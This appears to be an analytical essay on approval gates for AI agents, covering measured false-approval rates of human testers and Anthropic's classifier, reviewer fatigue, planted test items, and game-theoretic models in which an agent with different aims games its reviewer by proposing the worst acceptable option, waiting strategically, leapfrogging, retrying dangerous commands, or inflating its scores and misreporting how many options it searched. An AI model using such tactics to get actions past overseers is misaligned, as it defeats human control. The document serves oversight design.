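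The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed in other ways, such as working faster.

The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a mistake would not have harmed them. People may take more care with their own files. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and published the result in an article explaining why that product was becoming the default. The commands were clearly dangerous, and a classifier may do better on these than on borderline cases. In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, its true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In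 the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may use the two modes for different work.

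Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more carefully. That may be right, but neither figure separates $a$ from $b$. People can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, while a single command, such as running the tests, gives them little to disagree with.

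### What those rates do to the actions that run

Suppose 1% of an agent's submissions are dangerous, and the reviewer has the testers' false-approval rate of 0.864. The experiment didn't measure $a$, but the 97% approval rate suggests a value of about 0.97. The dangerous share of the approved actions is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.864}{0.01 \times 0.864 + 0.99 \times 0.97} = 0.0089,$$

so review lowers it from 1% to about 0.9%. Out of 10,000 submissions, 100 are dangerous and 86 of those run. The reviewer also refuses about 300 good actions, and reads 735 prompts for each dangerous one she stops.

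| Reviewer | $a$ | $b$ | $a/b$ | Bad share of approved actions, if 1% of submissions are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, whole study | 0.97 | 0.864 | 1.1 | 0.89% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.98% |
| Participants in Yan's study | 0.94 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 0.43% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 0.996 | 0.11 | 9.0 | 0.11% |

The classifier's $a$ comes from an earlier test in which it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions by Anthropic's employees, so the last row combines figures from two versions of the classifier.

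The third row comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which measured both rates on the same people. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the others.

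Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands and saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which showed an action they should have refused. The actions were also milder, and people disagreed about them. Participants approved a call to the airport 88% of the time and a public post about the user's travels 21% of the time. Someone who allows the call may want the agent to make it. The average $b$ across such actions depends heavily on which ones the researcher includes.

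Yan also tested whether people did better if they set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the tasks. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 40.3%, because these prompts appeared only where a participant had chosen "ask". Still, a person had approved most of the unwanted actions that ran in this group.

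### Why people approve what they should refuse

Part of the problem is what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Even an attentive reviewer will have a high $b$ if good and bad actions look the same.

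Reviewers also check some submissions more carefully than others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approve at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. So a team can't assume it reviews commands well just because it reviews code well.

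Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how carefully they review. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own behavior, and only 20% of the developers logged or audited the agent's actions, so most teams could not check such reports against a record.

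### When more review catches less

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent for long periods wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. If so, $a$ and $b$ depend on how many submissions the reviewer has already read, and each one makes her a little worse at judging the rest.

The number of dangerous actions a reviewer stops is the number that reach her times the share she catches. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous, and a filter sends her the ones that look riskiest. If it sends 50 that include 8 of the dangerous ones, and she catches 80% at that workload, she stops 6.4. If it sends all 200 and she catches only 40%, she stops 4. Sending her 50 is better in this case, even though two dangerous actions run without review.

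Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this trade-off for coding agents. A language model scored 125 actions for risk, and the gate sent every action above some score to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfect for the first $C$ reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%:

$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0, \ell - C)\right),$$

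where $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far. With $C = 25$, reliability reaches its minimum after 65 reviews. (This $C$ is the reviewer's capacity, not the cost of a bad action.)

| Capacity $C$ | Escalation rate with the least harm | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
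| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, harm is lowest when the reviewer sees about two thirds of the actions. That result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, with no real reviewers involved, so 64% and 72% aren't reliable targets for designers. Many dangerous actions get through even at the best rate because the actions were deliberately difficult and the risk scores were poor at separating them. With better risk scores, the best escalation rate would probably be much lower. The simulation is useful mainly for showing that sending every action to a person can be the wrong policy, even if review time costs nothing.

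Turan also had a language model label the 125 actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less. But if they disagree about which actions are dangerous, $b$ has no single value until someone decides whose judgment to use.

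Fatigue also undermines the result about repeated attempts. On one kind of task, the share of approved actions that are good stays constant across attempts only if $a$ and $b$ stay constant. If each refusal leads to another prompt and each prompt makes the reviewer less careful, later approved actions are less likely to be good even when the task is no harder.

### Planting test items

Bad actions are usually too rare for a designer to measure $b$ from ordinary traffic. If 1% of submissions are bad, experts would have to label about 10,000 to find 100 bad ones. Planting bad actions, as in the earlier test for shared mistakes, takes less work.

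Anthropic's method of changing only the text on the screen is good because a planted command can't run even if the reviewer approves it. The gate should record the verdict, reveal that the item was a test, and then show the agent's real request. It must not pass the verdict to the agent, save it as a standing rule or count it towards a limit on refusals.

Each harmful item should have a harmless twin that looks similar, such as the same delete command run on a temporary folder instead of a shared one. The harmful items measure $b$, and the twins measure $a$ on difficult cases. Without the twins, a reviewer who refuses everything would look excellent. To measure $a$ on ordinary submissions, experts can label a random sample of what the reviewer approved and refused.

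The items should cover the kinds of harm the gate is meant to prevent, and the results should be reported separately for each kind, since the results for Yan's participants ranged from 21% to 88% depending on the action. Several experts should label every item before anyone uses it. Items they disagree about are worth keeping, but in a separate group, because approving one may not be a mistake.

Planted items should also be rare, perhaps one in every 100 or 200 prompts. Reviewers who see one every few minutes will start looking for them, and the test will then measure how well they perform when unusually alert. It is only fair to tell reviewers that tests happen, though not when. Knowing this may well make them more careful, in which case the measured rate applies only while the tests continue.

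### How many items, and how to read them

To estimate $b$ to within a margin $d$ with 95% confidence, a designer needs about

$$n = \frac{3.84\,b(1-b)}{d^2}$$

independent test items. If $b$ is near one half, that is 96 items for a margin of ten percentage points and 384 for a margin of five. To show that $b$ is very low takes more than a few successes. If a reviewer refuses all of $n$ harmful items, the 95% upper limit on $b$ is about $3/n$, so 60 refusals in a row support a claim that $b$ is below 5%, and 300 support one that it is below 1%.

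One person's verdicts on several items are not independent, so the formula for effective votes in the last section applies here too. If 20 reviewers judge 10 items each, and two verdicts by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 verdicts are worth 200/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71 independent ones. It is therefore better to spread the test items across many reviewers, unless the aim is to compare individuals. Comparing individuals is slow, because a reviewer who reads 50 prompts a day, with one in 150 planted, needs more than a year of working days to see 100 test items.

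The gate should place the items at random points in a session and record how many prompts came before each one. The designer can compare, say, the first 10 prompts with everything after the 50th. The test needs a little over 100 items in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate like the one Anthropic reports, from 17% to 5%. If the rate falls, the designer can shorten sessions, rotate reviewers as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, or send fewer routine actions for review. Time spent on each prompt is easy to log and may give an earlier warning, but it can mislead. Yu and colleagues found that the time from submission to review more than tripled, probably because changes waited longer in a queue, while comments became fewer.

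It is tempting to work out the share of bad submissions from the approval rate. If the overall rate is $r$, then

$$q = \frac{r-b}{a-b}.$$

Estimating the share of bad submissions from the approval rate works badly when the reviewer approves bad submissions almost as often as good ones. If the reviewer approves good submissions with probability $a = 0.97$ and bad ones with probability $b = 0.864$, an approval rate of 96.9% implies that 0.9% of submissions are bad, and a rate of 96.7% implies 2.8%, so an error of 0.2 percentage points in the approval rate triples the estimate. Having experts label a random sample is slower but doesn't have this problem.

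### When to stop the agent trying again

Some systems hand control to a person after a set number of refusals, such as auto mode's three in a row or 20 in a session. Reaching such a limit can show that something has gone wrong. If a reviewer refuses 3% of good actions at random, the chance that it refuses any given three in a row is about 1 in 37,000. Three straight refusals therefore suggest that the agent or the reviewer has misunderstood the task. The limit of 20 also rarely stops a session by accident, because a classifier that blocks 0.4% of good actions would have to judge about 5,000 of them to block 20.

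A limit protects only against actions that the reviewer usually refuses, so lowering $b$ has to come first. Suppose an agent has misread its instructions and every action it proposes is bad. The chance that the reviewer approves one before refusing three in a row is 30% with the classifier's $b$ of 0.11 and over 99% with the testers' 0.864.

To choose the limit, experts can label a sample of approved actions from the agent's first attempts, another from its second attempts, and so on. The agent should stop at the attempt where the share of approved actions that are good falls below $C/(1+C)$, where $C$ is again the harm of a bad action relative to the value of a good one. If a bad action does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the agent should stop once fewer than 80% of approved actions are good.

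When Anthropic's auto mode reaches its limit, it falls back to manual approval prompts, the kind that users approve 97% of the time. After repeated refusals, the next request is more likely than usual to be bad, but an ordinary prompt doesn't show this. The user should at least see the refused attempts and why they were refused, and it may be better for the agent to propose a new plan than another command.

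## When the agent's aims differ from the reviewer's

The guarantees so far assume that the agent submits whatever is best for the reviewer. An agent can break this assumption without being hostile. For example, if its developers trained it to pass automatic tests, it may submit the patch most likely to pass them rather than the one easiest to maintain. The reviewer doesn't see the patches it discarded, so she can influence the outcome only through what she approves. Economists have studied this kind of delegation since the 1970s.

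### Proposing one option out of many

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, consider an agent that finds $n$ options and proposes one to a reviewer. In one of their examples, companies look for ways to structure a merger and propose one to a regulator, who may suspect that another structure would have been better for the public. Option $i$ is worth $x_i$ to the reviewer and $y_i$ to the agent. These two values can be related in any way, but the options are independent of one another. The reviewer commits in advance to which proposals she will approve, and she can tell what a proposed option is worth to her. If she refuses it, nothing runs and both sides get zero.

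The benchmark is $M$, the average value the reviewer would get by examining the same $n$ options herself and taking the best. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that she can always secure at least $M/2$ by approving only options whose value to her meets a single threshold. This holds however much the agent's preferences differ from hers, even if she doesn't know what they are.

Suppose the agent finds three options, each with a value to the reviewer drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the reviewer did the search herself and picked the best option, she would get 0.75 on average.

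| Agent's preferences | Reviewer's average if she approves anything | Reviewer's average if she requires at least 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as hers | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Unrelated to hers | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Opposite to hers | 0.25 | 0.61 |

A threshold of 0.53 is the reviewer's best choice against an agent with opposite preferences, which always proposes the worst option she will accept. If the agent turns out to share her preferences, this threshold leaves her slightly worse off, because 15% of the time no option reaches 0.53 and nothing runs.

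### Why the agent's preferences don't matter

If the agent's options are listed from its favourite to its least favourite, the agent proposes the first one the reviewer will approve. Similarly, a chooser with a fixed threshold takes the first value that clears it. The agent's preferences determine only the order of the list, and the guarantee for a fixed threshold holds in any order.

The earlier proof for expiring options needs one change, because the order can now depend on what the options are worth to the reviewer. Let $T$ be her threshold. If only option $i$ clears it, the agent has to propose that option, and she gets $T$ plus the excess $x_i - T$. The chance that the other options all fall short doesn't depend on what option $i$ is worth, and it is at least the chance that every option falls short. The excesses therefore add at least as much to her average as the earlier proof requires,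 so a threshold of $M/2$ still guarantees her an average of at least $M/2$.

No approval rule can guarantee the reviewer more than half of what her own search would bring. The worst case resembles the earlier one with a sure action and a long shot. The agent finds many ordinary options worth 1 to her and, one time in 100, an option worth 100, but it prefers the ordinary ones. She averages 1 whether she accepts the ordinary options or holds out for the rare one, while her own search would average about 2. Accepting only some of the ordinary options hardly raises her average.

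She can do better if the agent's preferences are unrelated to hers, because the agent's proposal is then a typical option from above the threshold. Suppose she sets the threshold $T$ so that at least one option clears it with probability $1-1/e$, about 63%. If each option clears it with probability $r$, the proposal is worth $T + E[(X-T)^+]/r$ on average. Since $r$ is at most $1/n$, this average is at least $T + n\,E[(X-T)^+]$, which is at least $M$. She therefore averages at least $M$ when something clears the threshold, and at least 63% of $M$ overall.

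If the reviewer can also see how much the agent likes its proposal, Kleinberg and Kleinberg raise the guarantee to $0.745(1-6/n)$, which is higher than 63% when there are 40 or more options. Her threshold now rises with the agent's value for the proposal, because an agent that proposes a favourite may have found something better for her that it likes less. It proposes an option it barely likes only when she would refuse everything it found and likes more, so she has less to lose by approving.

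A more elaborate procedure wouldn't help the reviewer. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that a single proposal and a fixed set of acceptable options can reproduce the outcome of any procedure she might commit to. Asking for a shortlist, for instance, doesn't help if the agent can leave out the options it doesn't want her to choose.

In a variant of the model, both sides know the list of options but not which ones will work, and the agent checks them one at a time, at a cost. The reviewer counts these costs as losses. She can still secure half the net value of searching herself, but only with a different rule, under which she approves a working option only if $x - c/p$ is high enough, where $c$ is the cost of checking it and $p$ is the chance that it works. The same index determined the order of submission when reviews had a cost.

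### How many options the agent searched

The reviewer needs to know $n$ to set her threshold. Suppose the agent with opposite preferences finds 20 options instead of three. With uniform values and a threshold of $T$, she averages

$$T - T^n + \frac{1-T^{n+1}}{n+1}.$$

| Threshold | 3 options | 20 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

If the reviewer keeps the threshold at 0.53, the longer search makes her slightly worse off, because the agent can nearly always find an option that only just qualifies. Raising the threshold to 0.85 gives her most of the benefit of the longer search. But if the agent has only three options, no action runs 61% of the time at that threshold.

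With the right threshold, 20 options from an agent with opposite preferences are worth more to the reviewer (0.86) than three from an agent that shares her preferences (0.75). *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) makes a related point about delegation. Delegating every decision to an agent requires near-perfect alignment, but a capable misaligned agent can still be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one with less reach.

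### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee does not hold if the agent prefers no action, because the agent can propose nothing and no acceptance rule can prevent that.

The options also have to be independent. In the earlier example with doubling values, suppose the unknown point is where the actions stop being feasible, and the agent always prefers the smallest action the reviewer will accept. With ten actions, the reviewer averages 1 whatever threshold she chooses, compared with 5.5 if she searched herself. Variants of a single idea from one language model may also be correlated.

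The hardest condition for a safety gate to meet is that the reviewer can tell what a proposal is worth. If she can, the model can include harmful actions, because she will refuse anything below a positive threshold. If she can't, the agent's preferences matter a great deal. Anthropic's classifier let through 11% of dangerous commands. If it judged each attempt independently, an agent that tried ten different dangerous commands would get at least one approved 69% of the time.

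### Why an agent waits too long

Kleinberg and Kleinberg's agent sees all its options before it proposes one. In *Delegated online search*, Braun, Hahn and colleagues (2024) study an agent that must propose or discard each option as it comes up, such as a financial adviser who finds short-lived investments and earns commission on some of them. In the basic version, the agent can make only one proposal, and the reviewer again commits to a rule in advance.

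In their example there are two rounds. A different option comes up in each, with these values and probabilities:

| Round | Probability | Value to the agent | Value to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16 | 4 |

A reviewer who did the search herself would take the 8 if it came up in round 1 and otherwise wait for the 4. Her average would be 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.

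Now suppose the agent searches and the reviewer is willing to approve the option worth 16 to the agent. Waiting for that option is worth at least 0.25 × 16 = 4 to the agent, more than the 3 it can get in round 1. The agent therefore always waits, even when the option worth 8 to the reviewer has come up, and she gets at most 4.

The reviewer's best deterministic rule is to approve only the option worth 8 to her in round 1 and only the option worth 2 to the agent in round 2. Waiting is then worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 to the agent, so it proposes the 8 if it can. She averages 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 0.75 × 4 = 4.25. The rule requires her to refuse the other round 2 option, also worth 4 to her, because the prospect of getting it would make the agent wait instead of proposing the 8. If she can't see the agent's values, she can't tell the two round 2 options apart and can't average more than 4.

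The reviewer does better still with a random rule. If she approves the agent's favourite 37.5% of the time, waiting is worth 1.5 + 0.375 × 4 = 3 to the agent, the same as proposing in round 1. If the agent then proposes the 8, as Braun and colleagues assume it does when indifferent, her average rises to 4.53.

With more rounds, the reviewer can lose nearly everything because the agent waits. Braun and colleagues construct a case with $n$ rounds in which each option is worth 1 to the reviewer with probability $1/n$ and otherwise nothing. Its value to the agent is independent of this and is one of $n$ equally likely values, each $n^4$ times the one below. With ten rounds, each step up is a factor of 10,000. The next round has a 1 in 100 chance of bringing an option that is worth 1 to the reviewer and exactly one step higher to the agent, but that chance is still worth 100 times as much to the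 agent as the current option.

To stop the agent from waiting, the reviewer has to refuse the options it would wait for. If she approves an option in one round, she has to refuse anything the agent values more in every later round. The options she approves therefore have to shift from the agent's favourites in the early rounds to its least favourites in the late ones. At most $2n-1$ of the $n^2$ combinations of round and agent's value fit this pattern, and each brings her an acceptable option with probability $1/n^2$. With ten rounds, no deterministic rule gives her more than a 0.19 chance of getting an acceptable option, compared with 0.65 if she searched herself. With 100 rounds, the figures are 0.02 and 0.63.

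In general, the reviewer's guarantee is of order $1/n$ of what she would get by searching herself. She can always secure $1/n$ by picking the round with the highest average value to her, approving whatever the agent proposes in that round, and rejecting everything in the other rounds.

If the agent can make $k$ proposals, or see $k$ rounds ahead, the guarantee improves to order $k/n$. If the agent can make a proposal in every round, the reviewer can remove the problem entirely by announcing that once the agent skips a round, she will refuse every later proposal. The agent then has to show her every option, and she can choose as if she were searching herself. In the two-round example, this restores her average to 5. However, she has to read every proposal and know when the agent has skipped an option.

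### How far the two sides' values differ

The worst case needs an agent whose values range from $10^4$ to $10^{40}$ when there are ten rounds, which is hardly realistic. Braun and colleagues also give bounds that don't depend on the number of rounds. Let $\gamma$ be the largest factor by which the two sides disagree about how much better one option is than another. If the reviewer values one option at twice as much as another and the agent values it at six times as much, they disagree by a factor of 3. Up to constant factors, the bounds for large $\gamma$ are:

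| What the reviewer knows about the agent's values | She can secure | No rule can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| The value of each proposal to the agent | $1/\log\gamma$ | $\log\log\gamma/\log\gamma$ |
| Only the distribution of its values | $1/\gamma$ | $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ |
| Nothing | $1/\gamma$ | $1/\gamma$ |

The reviewer gets the $1/\gamma$ guarantee by approving everything. To do better, she can sort the options into bins by the ratio of her value to the agent's, so that the ratio varies by at most a factor of two within a bin, and approve options from only one bin. She and the agent nearly agree about the options in that bin, so when the agent searches it for its own benefit, she gets at least half of what she could get by searching it herself. If $\gamma$ is 1,000, ten bins are enough, and the best one is worth at least a tenth of what she could get by searching all the options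 herself. Approving options only from that bin therefore guarantees her at least 1/20 of that amount, compared with 1/1,000 if she approves everything.

An agent that values all acceptable options equally has no reason to wait, and proposes the first one it finds. More generally, if the agent's values take only $\beta$ different levels and the reviewer can see them, she can secure a fraction of order $1/\beta$ by approving only actions at the level that is best for her. This is a reason to reward an agent simply for completing an approved action, because finer distinctions in the reward give it a reason to wait.

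### When the reviewer can't commit

All these results require the reviewer to keep to her announced rule, which can be hard. In the example with three uniform options, suppose the agent proposes an option worth 0.4 to her, below her threshold of 0.53. If she refuses, she gets nothing, so she is tempted to approve. An agent that expects her to give in will propose the option that is worst for her, and her average falls from 0.61 to 0.25.

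If the agent can propose again, the reviewer may refuse an acceptable proposal in the hope of a better one, as a president may veto a bill to get a revised version. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, analyse this as a game in which a proposer makes one proposal after another until the other side accepts. The proposer doesn't know what the other side wants, but learns from each refusal.

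Suppose an agent wants to rewrite a whole module. It proposes a share of the module to rewrite, from 0 to 1, and values the rewrite at that share. The reviewer is one of two types, whose ideal shares are 0.4 and 0.65. A reviewer with ideal $v$ values a rewrite of size $a$ at $v - |v-a|$, and values no rewrite at zero. If the alternative is no change, a reviewer who wants 0.4 will therefore accept anything up to 0.8, and one who wants 0.65 will accept a full rewrite. Both sides are patient, so they lose little by waiting for another proposal.

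If the agent starts by proposing a full rewrite and proposes smaller ones after refusals, it has to go down to 0.8. The reviewer who wants 0.65 expects this and refuses the full rewrite until the agent proposes 0.8. The agent ends up with about 0.8 from either reviewer.

The agent can also start low. Suppose it proposes 0.3 first, and the reviewer who wants 0.4 accepts. The reviewer who wants 0.65 likes 0.3 and a full rewrite equally, so she would refuse a first proposal very slightly below 0.3. The agent learns from that refusal which type it faces, so it moves up to a full rewrite and has no reason to come down. She accepts because she no longer expects anything better. Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging.

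| | Result if she wants 0.4 | Result if she wants 0.65 | Her value, for each type | Agent's average, if 80% want 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts high and comes down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Agent starts low and goes up | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.86 |
| Reviewer commits to refuse anything above her ideal | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4 and 0.65 | 0.60 |

The agent does better by starting low if more than about 71% of reviewers want 0.65. In both cases the reviewer would do better to publish her ideal as a firm limit, because the agent would then propose exactly that.

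With a continuous range of reviewer types, the same game can have several equilibria (outcomes in which each side responds as well as it can to the other). In some, the agent compromises so quickly that most reviewers get nearly what they want. In others, the agent does about as well as if it could commit to its own sequence of proposals. Ali and colleagues interpret this difference as one of norms, meaning what each side expects of the other. The analysis also applies to a committee that votes by majority, with the median member acting as the single reviewer, as long as the agent learns only whether each proposal passed.

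When the reviewer explains a refusal, her reason helps an agent that shares her aims to find a better action, but an agent with different aims can use it to work out the least it has to concede. A firm approval rule limits this risk, because what the agent learns about the reviewer no longer changes what she will approve.

### When the agent decides whether to ask

Some systems let the agent decide when to consult a person. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows that this can fail even when both sides have the same aim. In Tong's model, the AI knows whether its proposed action is harmful and the human doesn't. The AI either acts or asks the human, who then either trusts the proposal or steps in and can stop it.

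In the main example, a warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Its planned grasp is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator can't see the sensor data and thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem, so the grasp looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 to her. If she treats a request from the robot as uninformative, she will tell it to go ahead. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

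The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a problem. The operator can then infer from a request that the grasp is harmful, and she stops it. The robot asks 30% of the time, so the average value rises from 49 to 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271. Asking is worthwhile even when the robot doesn't know whether the operator cares about the damage, as long as there is at least a 12% chance that she does. Tong describes the same problem for a coding agent supervised by a chief executive who can't read the code. The agent finds a hidden bug that its proposed change would expose.

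If a gate requires approval for every action, the operator learns nothing from being asked. She would see a prompt whether or not the shelf was sound, and would approve each time unless she thought the chance of a problem was above 34%. Tong suggests making requests scarce so that they carry information. Another remedy is to include the agent's findings in the prompt.

The operator's belief can change over repeated rounds, either because she learns from accidents or because the robot keeps asking until she takes its requests seriously. In Tong's version of the second case, she ignores the first request, so the robot is penalized for asking and the harm still happens once, but she steps in from the next round on.

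This solution relies on the agent and the reviewer sharing an aim. An agent that aims to get its action run has no reason to ask for approval when the action is harmful, so the lack of a request is not evidence that the action is safe. Fixed rules should decide which of such an agent's actions need approval.

### What the agent has to be capable of

*ALIGN* (2026) applies Kleinberg and Kleinberg's lemma to language-model agents that each choose one answer to propose. Its proofs assume that each agent maximises its own expected utility. Real agents may not have such a consistent objective, but some of the results don't require one.

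The one-half guarantee requires only that the agent propose an acceptable option if it has found one. The proof doesn't depend on why the agent chooses an option, so its choice among acceptable options can be inconsistent or random. If the gate allows unlimited attempts, the agent doesn't need to know the threshold. It can submit its options in any order until the reviewer approves one, and the result is the same as if it had known the threshold and proposed that option first. But the reviewer has to read more, and she must apply the same threshold to every attempt.

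An agent waits too long only if it has some foresight, or if training has shaped it to behave as though it does. An agent that submits the first acceptable option never passes up a good one to wait for one it prefers. With a fixed threshold, the reviewer then gets at least half of the prophet's expected value, even if the options expire. Improving an agent's planning abilities without changing its aims could therefore make the outcome worse for the reviewer.

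Leapfrogging also requires the agent to remember refusals, infer what they reveal about the reviewer, and pursue the same goal from one proposal to the next. The reviewer, in turn, must anticipate what the agent will do. An agent with no memory of earlier sessions can leapfrog only within a single session. In Tong's game, the AI has to predict how the human will respond to a request.

### Writing the acceptance rule

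A designer can make the reviewer's commitment more credible by putting the rule into software. If the gate automatically rejects any purchase above a set price, or any patch that fails a required test, the reviewer doesn't have to turn down a proposal that is slightly better than nothing. Publishing the rule also saves the reviewer from reading proposals that would fail it. The agent then learns the minimum it must offer, but the one-half guarantee holds even when the agent knows the threshold.

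The approval rule should depend on what the action is worth to the reviewer, measured with evidence the agent doesn't control. A rule such as "approve the best of three alternatives" is easy to exploit, because the agent can add two bad alternatives to the one it wants. The agent could also inflate its scores, so a high score from the agent shouldn't lower the threshold. If the designer can read the agent's real scores from its logs, then under the theory for unrelated preferences, the threshold should be higher for the options the agent likes best.

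The number of options should also come from the system's logs, because an agent that wants a lower threshold has a reason to underreport it. Near-duplicates inflate the count. If 20 patches are versions of three ideas, a threshold set for 20 independent options will usually leave the reviewer with nothing to approve.

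## How to read a worst-case guarantee

To rely on a guarantee such as one half, a designer has to know what the benchmark leaves out and which cases the model excludes.

### The benchmark faces the same reviewer

As the server example showed, the ratio leaves out the value that the agent and the prophet both lose to refusals, which can be nearly all of it. If the reviewer in the example of three actions with uniform values approves 1% of submissions instead of 80%, the agent and the prophet both average about 0.015. The ratio rises from 0.91 to 0.997, but an agent without a gate would average 0.695, so review has removed 98% of the value.

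To include that loss, compare the agent with a prophet nobody can refuse, who averages $E[\max_i X_i]$. Suppose every action has an acceptance probability of at least $p$ and verdicts don't depend on values. Let $i^*$ be the most valuable action. The ordinary prophet does at least as well as someone who tries only that action, so

$$E[\max_i A_i X_i] \ge E[A_{i^*} X_{i^*}] = E[p_{i^*} X_{i^*}] \ge p\,E[\max_i X_i].$$

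With immediate and independent verdicts, the agent gets at least half of the left-hand side, and so at least $p/2$ of $E[\max_i X_i]$.

The argument that Martinez and colleagues use for delays gives a slightly better bound. Each step adds $p_i E[(X_i - V_{i+1})^+]$ to the agent's expected value, which is at least $p\,E[(X_i - V_1)^+]$. Summed over all steps, this makes the total excess above $V_1$ at most $V_1/p$. The best action can't be worth more than $V_1$ plus the total excess, so $E[\max_i X_i] \le V_1 + V_1/p$, or

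$$V_1 \ge \frac{p}{1+p}\,E[\max_i X_i].$$

At $p = 0.8$ the floor is 0.44 instead of 0.40, and at $p = 0.1$ it is 0.09 instead of 0.05. No rule can guarantee more. Suppose the first action is certain to be worth 1, and the second has a very small chance of being extremely valuable. The second is accepted with probability $p$ and is worth 1 on average, counting refusals. The agent gets 1 on average, while a prophet whose choices are never refused gets nearly $1 + 1/p$. If a refusal also makes the agent lose $d$ later candidates on average, the same argument gives $p/(p+d+1)$.

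These bounds combine the loss from review with the loss from not knowing the future. Comparing the agent with and without the gate isolates the loss from review. With the gate, the agent can still submit the action it would have taken without it, and the reviewer will approve that action with probability at least $p$. The agent therefore keeps at least a fraction $p$ of its average without the gate, even if verdicts are slow or correlated. With an 80% chance of approval, review lowers the average by at most 20%. In the uniform example, the reduction is 20% when the agent has a single attempt and 10% when verdicts are immediate.

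All of this fails if the reviewer is more likely to refuse valuable actions. Suppose one action in 100 is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth 1. A reviewer who refuses only the valuable ones approves 99% of actions but lets through just 9% of their total value.

### Harm the agent cannot see

The model requires every action to have a value of zero or more. If the agent can see which actions have negative values and is free to do nothing, it never submits them. The guarantees then still hold, with each negative value counted as zero. They no longer hold if the agent can't see the harm or has to choose an action.

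Suppose an agent deletes old files, and each ordinary deletion is worth 1. One deletion in 1,000 would destroy a live database and lose 5,000, and the agent can't tell it from the others. The reviewer approves 97% of ordinary deletions and 40% of destructive ones, which is near the low end of measured false-approval rates. In 1,000 submissions, the ordinary deletions gain 969 and the destructive one loses 2,000 on average, for a net loss of 1,031. The prophet avoids the destructive deletion and gets 969, so the ratio is −1.06. If the database is worth 50,000, the ratio is about −20.

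The size of the harm affects the agent's total but not the prophet's. A large enough harm pushes the agent's total below any floor a designer proposes. The agent can avoid a loss only by submitting nothing, so the best floor any rule can have is zero.

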